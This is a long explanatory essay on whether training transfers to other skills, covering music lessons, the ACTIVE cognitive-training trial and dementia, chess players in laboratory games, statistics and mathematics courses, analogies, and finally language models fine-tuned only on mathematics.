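Bigand and Tillmann's objection to the 21 comparisons is convincing. Removing them gives a new figure of 0.23, but about 60% of the remaining comparisons used passive control groups. A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, so expectation and excitement could account for a good deal of that figure. They themselves call for new experiments with random assignment and fairer control groups.

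They also compared music with the targeted lessons in the 21 comparisons they had removed. The music groups did slightly worse, by 0.13 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.35 to 0.10). Bigand and Tillmann suggest that far transfer from music could be about as large as near transfer from language training. But with only eight studies, music could be a third of a standard deviation worse.

Music lessons may produce a small amount of far transfer in children. An effect of 0.23 would be worthwhile for a school, since music is cheap and enjoyable, but it would be much smaller than the gap between chess players and other people that first made people hopeful.

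### Speed training in old age

The other serious challenge to the sceptics comes from ACTIVE, an American trial of mental training for older people. It began in 1998 and randomly assigned 2,802 people, with an average age of 74, to training in memory, reasoning or speed, or to an untrained control group. The training took ten sessions of about an hour over five or six weeks. In the speed training, people had to find and identify objects on a screen, often while doing something else. As participants improved, the computer showed the objects more and more briefly. Some of those who had completed at least eight sessions received booster sessions about one and three years after the first course.

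In the early results, speed training improved speed by about 1.5 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on memory or reasoning. Reasoning training improved only reasoning, and memory training improved only memory.

*Ten-Year Effects of the ACTIVE Cognitive Training Trial on Cognition* (Rebok, Ball and colleagues, 2014) found that these gains persisted ten years later, with the speed group 0.66 standard deviations ahead on speed and the reasoning group 0.23 ahead on reasoning. All three trained groups also reported less difficulty than the control group with everyday tasks such as shopping, cooking and managing money.

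Rebok and colleagues describe this as transfer to daily life, but other parts of their data suggest an expectation effect instead. When testers had people carry out everyday tasks, the trained groups did no better than the control group. The memory group also reported the largest benefit in daily life, at 0.48, although its advantage on memory tests had almost disappeared. The trained groups may have felt more capable simply because they had taken a course, which the control group had not.

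The evidence on driving is also mixed. *Evidence for Narrow Transfer after Short-Term Cognitive Training in Older Adults*, a later study, notes that people who took the speed or reasoning training had fewer at-fault collisions over the next six years. But they had more collisions that were not their fault, and no fewer collisions overall. Better driving after speed training would be fairly near transfer anyway, since drivers also have to notice things quickly at the edge of their vision.

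Dementia is a more important outcome and seems much less closely related to the training. Edwards, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Speed of processing training results in lower risk of dementia*, reported that over ten years, people given speed training developed dementia at a rate 29% lower than the control group (a hazard ratio of 0.71). The confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 0.998, so the result was only just statistically significant.

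In February 2026, Coe, Miller and colleagues, in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, extended the follow-up to two decades. They used insurance records from Medicare, the American public health programme for older people, which were complete enough for 2,021 of the participants. Neither memory nor reasoning training significantly reduced diagnoses. These are the results for speed training:

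| Group | People diagnosed with dementia | Hazard ratio against the control group (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 239 of 491 (49%) | – |
| Everyone assigned to speed training | 223 of 512 (44%) | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) |
| Finished the first course, assigned to boosters | 105 of 264 (40%) | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) |
| Finished the first course, not assigned to boosters | 92 of 201 (46%) | 1.01 (0.81–1.27) |
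| Did not finish the first course | 26 of 47 (55%) | Not reported |

News reports concentrated on the 25% reduction among people assigned to boosters. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*, Baptiste Leurent, a medical statistician at University College London, objected that this group is not comparable to the control group, because it includes only people who were well enough to finish the first course, while the control group includes everybody. The fair comparison, between everyone assigned to speed training and everyone in the control group, showed no significant difference.

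Leurent's objection does not explain everything. People who finished the first course but were not assigned to boosters had also been healthy and persistent enough to finish, yet they did no better than the control group. Because boosters were assigned at random, the two groups of finishers can fairly be compared. The hazard ratio between them was 0.81, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.00, at the edge of significance.

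A borderline result is less impressive when a study makes many comparisons. In Spichak's *Can Brain Training Reduce Dementia Risk 20 Years Later?* (2026), the epidemiologist Sarah Ackley points out that the researchers ran more than 20 statistical tests and only two favoured the training. If 20 tests were independent and the training did nothing, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The tests in this study overlap, so the true figure is different, but running so many still makes a false positive more likely. Coe and colleagues also left the booster sessions out of their preregistered analysis plan, an omission they describe as an oversight. One of them, Karlene Ball, owns stock in the company that sells the speed training.

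The dementia finding is therefore an interesting lead that needs another trial. Even if correct, it would not be far transfer in the usual sense. Speed training did not improve people's memory or reasoning in tests during the first two years. If the training delays dementia, it probably does so by slowing the decline of abilities people already have, as a drug might, without teaching them anything they can use on a new problem.

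## Chess masters and footballers in laboratory games

Economists have paid chess masters and other professional competitors to play short, unfamiliar games, and compared their choices with the game-theoretic solutions. If expertise in one game improved strategic skill in general, the improvement should show in these games, which have simple rules but require players to look ahead or anticipate a rival.

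### The centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or pass. If a player stops, the game ends and both collect the amounts for that turn. If the player passes, the total doubles and the other player decides. These are the usual payoffs, in dollars:

| Turn | Who decides | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | Second player | 2 | 8 |
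| 3 | First player | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | Second player | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | First player | 64 | 16 |
| 6 | Second player | 32 | 128 |
| Nobody stops | – | 256 | 64 |

Backward induction solves the game by starting from the last turn. At turn 6 the second player gets $128 by stopping and $64 by passing, and so will stop. The first player can foresee this at turn 5 and will also stop, because stopping pays $64 and passing only $32. The same comparison favours stopping at turn 4 ($32 against $16), turn 3 ($16 against $8), turn 2 ($8 against $4) and turn 1 ($4 against $2). Two players who reason this way, and trust each other to do so, receive $5 between them when they could have shared $320.

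Very few people play like this. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) reports that only 37 of 662 games ended at turn 1 in the first experiments, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published in 1992. According to an account from Caltech, which hosted the experiments, only one of the 138 players stopped at every opportunity.

### Tournaments in Spain and the United States

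Chess players often work backward from a position they want to reach, so they might be expected to do better at the centipede game. In *Field Centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had tournament players play it against one another, and 69% of them stopped at turn 1. causal-methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), a teaching notebook that uses their data, covers 211 games at three tournaments in Spain. All 26 players who moved first and held the top title, Grandmaster, stopped at turn 1. So did 22 of the 29 International Masters and 11 of the 15 Federation Masters, the next two titles down, and about six in ten of the other players. Among university students, 7.5% stopped at turn 1.

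Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, repeated the experiment at two American tournaments in 2008 and got almost the opposite result:

| | Spanish tournaments | American tournaments |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 211 | 102 |
| First players who stopped at turn 1 | 69% | 3.9% |
| Grandmasters who stopped at turn 1 | 26 of 26 | 0 of 16 |
| Other games in the session | None | Two, with the same partner |

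The American players sat in separate rooms and sent their moves by instant message. They did not know who their partner was, but because they were in a tournament hotel, they probably assumed it was another chess player. The gap between the two studies is far too large to be due to chance. The additional games cannot explain it either, because players did not know in advance that they would play more than one, and only 1.9% of the pairs who played the centipede game first stopped at turn 1.

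Levitt and his co-authors suggest that their players saw the game as a chance to cooperate. Tournament players sometimes agree on a draw before a game, or arrange to split the prize money 60–40 whoever wins. One Grandmaster said he would have stopped against an enemy who might use the money to hurt him. "But this man is my friend. I can trust him. I will continue." His game went to the final turn. This may well explain the American result, but players in Spain presumably make similar arrangements, so the difference between the countries is still unexplained.

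Different expectations could produce both results. A player does best by stopping or passing according to what they expect others to do, so two groups who reason equally well could develop opposite habits. Laboratory experiments by Palacios-Huerta and Volij support the idea that expectations matter. Students stopped at turn 1 about ten times as often against chess players as against other students. They did so because they had a different kind of opponent in mind, not because they had become ten times better at backward induction. Over ten rounds against changing partners, they could also learn how chess players tended to play.

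### Reasoning backward in a race to 100

A choice in the centipede game depends on whether the player can reason backward, what the player expects of the opponent, and whether the player minds taking the opponent's money. Levitt and colleagues used their two additional games to measure backward reasoning by itself. In both, players take turns adding a whole number to a running total, and whoever makes it exactly 100 wins $10 while the loser gets nothing. Players can add from 1 to 10 in one version and from 1 to 9 in the other.

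The solution again comes from working backward. In the 1-to-10 version, a player who brings the total to 89 is certain to win, because the opponent must then leave it between 90 and 99. A player who reaches 78 can always reach 89 next, because the opponent must leave the total between 79 and 88. Subtracting 11 repeatedly gives the earlier safe totals of 67, 56, 45, 34, 23, 12 and 1. The first player therefore wins by opening with 1 and moving to the next safe total on every turn. In the 1-to-9 version, the safe totals are 10, 20, 30 and so on, and the second player can always win because the first player cannot reach 10 in one move. A winning move works against any opponent, so players don't need to predict what the other will do.

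In 57% of the 1-to-9 games, one of the players took control at 10 and made no mistake afterwards. In the 1-to-10 version, a player took control on the opening move and kept it in only 13% of games, and in about two-thirds nobody took lasting control until 78 or 89. Both versions require the same reasoning, but multiples of ten are much easier to notice than numbers like 67 and 78. Some players probably succeeded in the easier version by spotting round numbers rather than by working back from 100.

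Skill at chess made little difference. At their first opportunity in the 1-to-10 version, 5 of 25 Grandmasters (20%) found the solution, compared with about 10% of all players, a difference that could be luck. The weakest group, rated below 2,000, did about as well as the average. Levitt and colleagues did not test people who don't play chess on the same races, so their results can't show whether chess players have any advantage. They mention an experiment by Dufwenberg, Sundaram and Butler in which 14% of players solved a related game on the first move. The comparison is rough because that game takes six steps of reasoning and the race to 100 takes ten.

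The order of the games mattered more than chess titles did. Pairs who had already played the 1-to-9 version solved the 1-to-10 version by the time the total reached 12 in 29% of games, against 14% for pairs who played the 1-to-10 version first. This is near transfer, since the two versions are almost identical, and most pairs still missed the connection. Starting with the centipede game seemed to hurt performance. Only 6% of pairs who started with it solved the 1-to-10 version on the first move, against 20% of those who started with the races. Levitt and colleagues think the centipede game may have put players in a cooperative frame of mind, though the players may also just have been tired.

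The same people played every game, so their results can show whether good backward reasoners stop early in the centipede game. Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none stopped at turn 1. Among the players who had solved neither race before its last stage, 2 of 55 stopped at turn 1. Passing in the centipede game therefore doesn't indicate that a player cannot reason backward.

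### When stopping at once is the wrong move

Backward induction recommends stopping at turn 1 only if the opponent would stop at turn 2. Suppose the first player plans to pass once and then stop at turn 3. This brings $16 if the opponent passes and $2 if the opponent stops. If p is the chance that the opponent passes, the average is:

16p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 14p

Passing at turn 1 has a higher expected payoff than taking the certain $4 if the second player's chance of passing at turn 2 is above 1/7, or about 14%. In the American games, second players passed about 90% of the time at turn 2, and first players who passed at turn 1 earned $44.85 on average, about eleven times the $4 they would have got by stopping. The Grandmasters who passed were therefore right to ignore the textbook answer, which is to stop at turn 1.

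Stopping at once may not even have been the best choice in Spain. Eleven International and Federation Masters there passed at turn 1. In eight of those games the opponent stopped immediately, leaving them $2, and in the other three they got another turn and took $16. That averages about $5.80, more than the $4 they had turned down. Eleven games are too few to settle the question, but they show that passing can earn more on average even when most opponents stop immediately.

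Iriberri and colleagues tested 16 versions of the game to find out why people pass. They chose the payoffs so that altruism, dislike of inequality, simple mistakes and limited reasoning about the opponent would lead to different choices. In most versions, only about 10% of people stopped at turn 1. Two explanations covered most of the others. Some people made mistakes, which were rarer when they cost more money, and other people did only limited reasoning about their opponent.

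Others fitted a level-k model, which also describes the reasoning in the two-thirds guessing game. A level-1 player assumes that the opponent is equally likely to stop at the first, second or third chance or never to stop. With the payoffs above, a first player who assumes this expects $4 from stopping at turn 1, $12.50 from planning to stop at turn 3, $34.50 from planning to stop at turn 5 and $74.50 from never stopping, and so always passes. A second player who expects constant passing will stop at turn 6 for $128. A first player who expects that will stop at turn 5, and each further round of this reasoning moves the stop one turn earlier. A player can therefore reason carefully about an opponent and still pass several times.

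Preferences such as altruism explained almost nothing in these experiments, but they are harder to dismiss at the American tournaments. Nineteen players there reached turn 6, where a player who passes gives up $64, the opponent gains $224, and the game ends. Seven of them passed. Two of the fifteen players with perfect results in the races reached this turn, and both passed. These two could hardly have misunderstood the game, so they probably wanted something other than the most money for themselves. Grading people or language models against the game-theoretic answer can make such a preference look like a lack of skill.

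### Guessing what other people will guess

The two-thirds guessing game is a better test of anticipating others, because a good player has no reason to be generous and can do well without choosing the textbook answer of zero. Bühren and Frank (2010), in *Chess players' performance beyond 64 squares*, ran a game of this type with more than 6,000 chess players, from amateurs to the world's best. Grandmasters played much like other people, even when all their opponents were of about their own strength. Bühren and Frank concluded that chess players' skills are mostly specific to chess.

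The Grandmasters are harder to defend than the centipede players, even if they knew better than to choose zero against ordinary people. If a crowd's average guess is 30, the winning number is 20, so someone who anticipated the crowd correctly would guess well below its average. Unusually good strategists should therefore guess about a third lower than everyone else. If they guess the same as everyone else, they have failed to anticipate the crowd, whatever its average is.

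The argument is a little weaker when Grandmasters play one another, because each may expect the others to guess like ordinary people. But if they all reasoned one step further than the public and knew this about one another, their guesses would still be lower. The study is large and covers the whole range of chess ability, which makes it the clearest evidence here that skill at anticipating an opponent in chess does not carry over to a new game.

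### Penalty kicks and mixed strategies

In chess and the race to 100, a player can announce a winning move in advance and still win. A footballer taking a penalty cannot. The ball reaches the goal so quickly that the goalkeeper has to choose a side at about the moment of the kick, and a kicker who always chooses the same side is easy to stop. Game theory recommends a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose a kicker is more accurate to the right, and scores at these rates:

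| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the left | 50% | 90% |
| Kick to the right | 90% | 70% |

Left and right are from the kicker's point of view. If the kicker goes left with probability p, the scoring rate is 90 − 40p when the goalkeeper dives left and 70 + 20p when the goalkeeper dives right. The two are equal when p is one-third, and the kicker then scores about 77% of the time whatever the goalkeeper does. If the kicker went left half the time, the goalkeeper could dive left every time and cut the rate to 70%. Choosing the strategy with the best guaranteed result is called minimax.

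The kicks also have to be unpredictable. A kicker who goes left on every third penalty has the right proportions, but a goalkeeper who notices the pattern can save far more of them. Most people randomize badly in laboratory games, but professionals' choices in real matches, such as where to serve in tennis, have generally come close to minimax.

*Experientia Docet* (2008), an earlier paper by Palacios-Huerta and Volij, tested whether footballers use this skill in the laboratory. Professionals played a simple game with two choices each and a more complicated one that Barry O'Neill devised in 1987. In O'Neill's game, each player secretly chooses a joker or one of three number cards. One player wins if both choose jokers or if they choose different number cards, and the other player wins otherwise. Minimax play means choosing the joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time. The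 footballers came close to minimax in both games, but students did not. Palacios-Huerta and Volij took this as evidence that skill and experience transfer from a familiar setting to an unfamiliar one.

Two challenges followed. Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, could not reproduce the result with professional footballers in the United States or with world-class poker players. The poker result is particularly hard to explain if skills transfer, since being unpredictable is a large part of how these players make their living.

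Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, reanalysed the original footballers' data and found that their play was not minimax. Players who chose an action too often in the first half of the experiment tended to choose it too rarely in the second. Suppose the right proportion is one-third, and a player chooses the action half the time at first and one-sixth of the time later. The overall proportion is exactly right, but an attentive opponent could exploit the player in both halves. By this standard, the students in the original study were closer to minimax than the professionals.

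Departing from minimax can be sensible against a weak opponent, just as passing can be in the centipede game. If the goalkeeper in the example dives left half the time, a kicker who always shoots right will score 80% of the time, more than the 77% that minimax guarantees. But the drift that Wooders found would be a good response only if opponents kept drifting in a matching way, and it looks more like the ordinary human habit of trying to even things out. The footballers' result was the strongest evidence that professionals carry a strategic skill into an unfamiliar game, but after Wooders' analysis it offers little support for that idea.

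## Courses that do improve reasoning elsewhere

Courses that teach a general rule outright have a better record of improving reasoning in other areas than chess or football, where players have to work out for themselves whether anything in the game applies elsewhere. The most thoroughly studied example is the law of large numbers, which means that a large random sample usually resembles its population more closely than a small one does. Most people rely on this idea when they think about lotteries, but far fewer do so when they judge a college or a new acquaintance.

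### Twenty-five minutes with an urn

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tried to change this with a short lesson. They randomly assigned 347 adults and high-school students, in small groups, to different kinds of training. Some read a four-page explanation and watched an experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from an urn that was 70% blue and 30% red. Samples of 4 typically miss the true proportion by about 23 percentage points, and samples of 25 by about 9. Others read three worked examples about everyday events, and some had both the explanation and the examples.

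Everyone then wrote answers to 15 everyday problems. In one, a man called Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and concludes that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. A good answer is that Keith has seen far fewer plays than the old man.

| Training | Answers that used a statistical idea | Share of those that used it well |
|---|---|---|
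| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition only | 44% | 58% |
| Explanation and urn | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Explanation, urn and examples | 64% | 71% |

The worked examples all dealt with things that can be measured objectively, but they improved answers about lotteries and matters of taste just as much. In a second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, Fong and his co-authors varied the subject of the examples and found no special benefit for problems on the same subject. Training also made people slightly too ready to apply the rule. On three problems where sample size was not the flaw, about 16% of trained people still criticized it, compared with about 10% of untrained people.

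These results came from tests taken immediately after the lesson, with booklets that told people the law might help with many of the problems. Another experiment removed both advantages. The researchers picked male students at random from an introductory statistics course and telephoned half of them in the first week of term and half in the last, supposedly for a survey about sport. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer is that the winner probably had an unusually good first year, which he is unlikely to repeat. 16% of students gave this kind of answer at the start of term, and 37% did at the end.

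The course also helped with a question about early-season batting averages, but not with two others in the survey. Fong and colleagues did not telephone students on other courses, so some of the improvement may have come from a term at university rather than from the statistics course. In *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking*, Neilens (2005) taught the same law and also found more analytic answers to everyday problems. However, the training eliminated bias only in people's written justifications, so a short course may change how people explain a judgement more easily than it changes the judgement itself.

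### What graduate students take from their subject

Graduate school provides more training. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) tested new students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan and retested 206 of them two years later. One question described an unpopular police chief whose mayor credited him with a 12% fall in crime. Students had to pick the evidence that most weakened the mayor's claim. The correct answer was that crime had fallen by 18% in the two most similar nearby cities.

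Psychology and medical students became much better at problems like this, while law and chemistry students did not improve significantly. On problems about "if" statements, the law, medical and psychology students all improved, but the chemistry students again did not. All four groups made small gains in verbal reasoning, so the chemistry students were still learning.

Lehman and colleagues attribute the differences to what each course teaches. Medical students learn to interpret unreliable tests and to allow for confounding factors, such as smokers' tendency to drink more coffee. Law students spend much of their time on permissions and obligations, many of which take the form "if you do this, you must do that". The early years of chemistry training mostly cover causes that reliably produce their effects, so students get little practice with uncertain evidence.

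The chemistry group at Michigan was small, and many of its members had left. Lehman and colleagues therefore compared first-year and third-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The figures are percentages of correct answers, adjusted for admissions scores:

| Students | Statistics and method, first year | Statistics and method, third year | "If" problems, first year | "If" problems, third year |
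|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, clinical and similar psychology | 40.5 | 64.2 | 32.7 | 51.6 |
| Physiological and experimental psychology | 47.4 | 36.1 | 53.3 | 36.1 |
| Chemistry | 29.0 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 31.3 |

None of the declines was statistically significant, and the physiological and experimental groups had only eight and nine people. The researchers also split the psychologists into groups only after seeing a smaller overall gain than at Michigan. If the difference between the groups is real, it is important because both kinds of psychologist are formally trained in statistics. Lehman and colleagues think social psychologists improve more because their research makes them apply statistics to everyday events.

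Of the four subjects, chemistry most resembles the problems with exact answers that developers use to train language models. It is as demanding as the others, but two years of it produced no detectable gain on either kind of reasoning. Students seem to have improved at the particular kinds of reasoning that their courses made them practise.

### A year of mathematics and the word "if"

Mathematics should give students good practice with "if" statements, since much of it consists of working out what follows from an assumption. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, followed 44 students in England who had chosen to continue with mathematics after 16, and 38 who were taking English literature without mathematics. Both groups took a test of 32 abstract inferences at the beginning and end of the school year.

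A person can try to draw four inferences from the rule "if a card has a T on it, it also has a 7". The last column shows the change over the year in how often the mathematics students accepted each inference, in standard deviations.

| Inference | Told | Conclusion | Valid? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | T | 7 | Yes | +0.41 |
| Denying the antecedent | No T | No 7 | No | −0.61 |
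| Affirming the consequent | 7 | T | No | −0.47 |
| Modus tollens | No 7 | No T | Yes | −0.45 |

The literature students did not change significantly on any of the four inferences. The mathematics students became better at three and worse at modus tollens. They seemed increasingly to treat the rule as irrelevant unless the card had a T on it. This is a sensible way to avoid the two fallacies, but it also leads students to miss modus tollens, which is valid.

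Attridge and Inglis suggest that this reflects the direction of reasoning in school mathematics. A student solving an equation starts from what the question gives and works forward. Modus tollens works backward, and students rarely need it until they meet proof by contradiction, which this course did not cover. The course also did not teach "if" statements explicitly, and only one of the 929 examination questions set over three years contained an "if … then" sentence. The students had apparently picked up a habit of reasoning, including its weakness on modus tollens, from practice alone.

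This weakness could matter to a strategist, because people need modus tollens to recognise that a plan has failed. An example is "If the lower price were attracting customers, sales would have risen. They haven't, so it isn't." However, the test used letters and numbers, so it cannot show whether mathematics students are slower to give up on a bad price.

The students had chosen their subjects, and the mathematics group began with higher scores on an intelligence test. The groups still developed differently after Attridge and Inglis adjusted for these starting scores, and changes in intelligence scores did not explain the difference. The same course might still do less for students who did not want to take it. *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* describes follow-ups of up to two years with a similar pattern, including a second study in which English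 mathematics students became less likely to accept modus tollens.

Teaching logic directly may not improve reasoning. In a well-known puzzle, people see four cards, marked A, B, 4 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a vowel on one side means an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but only about 20% of people in one experiment solved it, while about 60% solved a version that described, in equally general terms, a precondition for taking some action. Lehman and colleagues report that even a whole course in logic failed to improve performance on such puzzles, whereas a brief lesson on obligations did help. A rule can therefore be very general and still be of little use if it is unconnected to how people already think about permissions, causes or evidence.

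### Algebra to physics, but not back

How a lesson presents a rule can also decide whether the rule spreads. Bassok and Holyoak (1989), in *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics*, taught six able ninth-graders about arithmetic progressions, which are sequences that grow by the same amount at every step. They taught six others about motion with constant acceleration. The two topics share their mathematics, including this formula:

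total = number of terms × (first term + last term) / 2

A mechanic who cuts nine rods whose lengths rise evenly from 6 to 10 feet needs 9 × 8 = 72 feet of metal. A jet that accelerates evenly for eight seconds, covering 25 metres in the first second and 375 in the last, travels 8 × 200 = 1,600 metres.

A day later each student tried problems from the other topic, and nobody mentioned a connection. The algebra students used their new method on 13 of the 18 physics problems, which they simply treated as more progressions. The physics students used theirs on only 2 of the 18 algebra problems. The same student did both, and she saw the connection slowly, by noticing that the initial width of a growing tree was "like the beginning speed".

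The physics students got just as many answers right, because they could add up the terms one at a time. On the problem that required a total, this took them an average of 3.9 minutes, compared with 2.1 minutes for the algebra students on the matching physics problem. The number of correct answers alone would not have shown the transfer.

The exact percentages mean little with six students in each group, but a second experiment helped explain the asymmetry. Bassok and Holyoak taught progressions to 22 college students, each of whom saw word problems about only money, only people or only moving objects. Those who had seen only moving objects used the method on 85% of the new problems about money or people, so learning from motion problems did not in itself stop students from applying the method elsewhere. The physics lesson had presented the equations as facts about speed and acceleration,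 while the algebra lesson presented them as a method for any quantity that grows steadily.

This experiment also shows that varied examples are not always necessary. The college students had been solving word problems for years and had presumably learned that the story seldom affects the method. Someone without that experience might not know which details to ignore.

Even algebra students apparently found it harder to recognise familiar mathematics in physics problems after reading about the concepts of motion. In a third experiment, those who read several pages about these concepts before trying the problems used the algebraic method on only 35% of them. Students who read a general introduction to physics, or just a short heading, used it on 59%.

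### Noticing that an old solution applies

Recognition is even harder when the two problems come from unrelated fields. In a classic puzzle, a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

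In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave people a story about a general who captures a fortress by dividing his army into small groups and sending them down many roads at once. When told to use the story as a hint, 76% found at least the main idea of the solution to a medical problem with a similar solution, compared with 8% of people without the story. The hint also worked when people had to pick out the right story from memory. Twelve people memorised the general's story and two irrelevant ones, then learned that one of the three might help. Eleven solved the problem.

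People did much worse without a hint. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, as summarised by Pedone (2001), about 10% of people found the solution with no story, about 30% found it after reading the story, and roughly another 50% found it once they were told to use the story. Most people could therefore recall and adapt the story's solution, but many of them did not think to try until they were told to.

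Analogies can also hinder problem solving. People given the general's story proposed 1.2 other solutions on average, compared with 2.1 for people without it. In a smaller experiment, Gick and Holyoak gave ten people a version in which the general digs a tunnel. Eight suggested reaching the tumour by surgery or a tube, which the problem ruled out, as did five of ten people given no story. The difference is small, but it illustrates how a learner can carry over a solution that does not fit.

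According to Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), the best-established way to help people recognise a familiar structure is to have them compare two examples while learning. The comparison makes it easier to see what the examples have in common. Someone who reads only about the general may remember a fact about fortresses, but is more likely to remember the idea of converging weak forces after comparing the general with firefighters spraying a blaze from several sides.

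### Market sums and school sums

People may not recognise even very simple mathematics in a new setting. In 2025 Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in *Nature* on 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all of them handled complicated transactions well. For example, if a customer buys 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilo and 1.4 kilos of onions at 15 rupees a kilo, the seller has to work out 16 + 21 = 37 rupees and give the right change. Yet these children could not solve equally hard or easier sums in the abstract form that schools use.

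The researchers also tested 471 children from nearby schools who had never sold anything. These children were more accurate than the working children on simple abstract sums, but only 1% of them solved a market problem that more than a third of the working children solved. Memorised prices, help from others and stronger incentives did not explain the working children's success in the market.

It is more surprising that school arithmetic failed to carry over, because arithmetic is an abstract rule that applies to anything countable. Failure to recognize where the rule applies may not be the whole explanation. The schoolchildren relied on slow written methods and had trouble combining operations, so many were weak at arithmetic to begin with. Nobody assigned the children to markets or schools at random, so other differences between the groups may also have contributed. But neither group's skill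 carried over to the other's problems, which shows that a shared rule is not enough if each group has learned to use it in only one form.

### Programming and extra years of school

Programming courses have had better results. In 2019 Ronny Scherer, Fazilat Siddiq and Bárbara Sánchez Viveros pooled 105 studies of people learning to program. The average effect was 0.75 standard deviations on other programming tasks (near transfer) and 0.47 on skills outside programming (far transfer). Creative thinking and mathematics were among the skills that improved most, while literacy barely improved.

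An effect of 0.47 is much larger than the far transfer from chess or music lessons. But effects were smaller in studies where the control group was also taught something, as happened with music and working-memory training. "Far" transfer here also includes mathematics, which shares variables, step-by-step procedures and exact notation with programming, so the theory of identical elements predicts some improvement there. The benefit may still be real, but these two points leave much less evidence that programming improves thinking in general.

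Ordinary schooling has the largest and most reliable effect. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, in a 2018 meta-analysis of 42 datasets with more than 600,000 people, estimated that an additional year of education raises IQ by between one and five points. They used three kinds of study that avoid or reduce the error that made Latin look so powerful:

| Comparison | Gain per year of education |
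|---|---|
| People with different amounts of education, adjusted for earlier intelligence | 1.2 IQ points |
| People before and after a change in the length of compulsory schooling | 2.1 IQ points |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 IQ points |

A person can raise their IQ score without raising their general ability, because the test adds up results on several kinds of task and they may improve at only some of them. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary examined this possibility in 2015 using data from 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten different tests at about 70. If education had improved a single general ability, people with more schooling should have been ahead on every test, and furthest ahead on the tests that depend most on that ability. The results fitted better with education improving particular skills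 directly. This conclusion is less secure than the finding that scores rise, because it relies on comparing statistical models and nobody assigned the participants to stay in school.

School therefore probably improves a wide range of abilities by teaching many different things. The courses that improved reasoning outside their own subject taught a rule without tying it to one topic, and connected it to the kinds of judgement people already make. Practice on varied problems helps learners see which details they can ignore, though students who already know this may need only one kind of example. Learners also have to recognise, often without a hint, that a new situation calls for the rule. Mathematics has plenty of abstract rules, and word problems add some variety, but students in a mathematics lesson usually know in advance that mathematics will solve the exercise.

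## Language models trained only on mathematics

Thorndike could not randomly assign pupils to Latin or cooking, so abler pupils may have chosen the harder subjects. Researchers who study language models can train identical copies of one model on different material and give them all the same tests, so differences in initial ability can't explain differences in the results. Several groups ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026, though with models much smaller than the best current ones.

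### Learning from a checker and from a teacher

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open base model from Alibaba, on 47,000 mathematics problems and nothing else. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. They trained the other two by supervised fine-tuning. A larger model wrote solutions to the same problems, the researchers removed those with wrong answers, and the two copies learned to reproduce the rest. One copy imitated long solutions, which the larger model writes in its "thinking" mode, and the other imitated short ones. Each of the three copies went through the problems about one and a half times.

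The researchers then gave all three copies, and the base model, twelve tests. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, long solutions | Imitation, short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
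| GPQA (graduate science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
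| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score on every test. The copy trained to imitate long solutions scored almost as high on the AIME, but it got worse at programming and medical questions. It also did badly on the last four tests, which depend less on reasoning.

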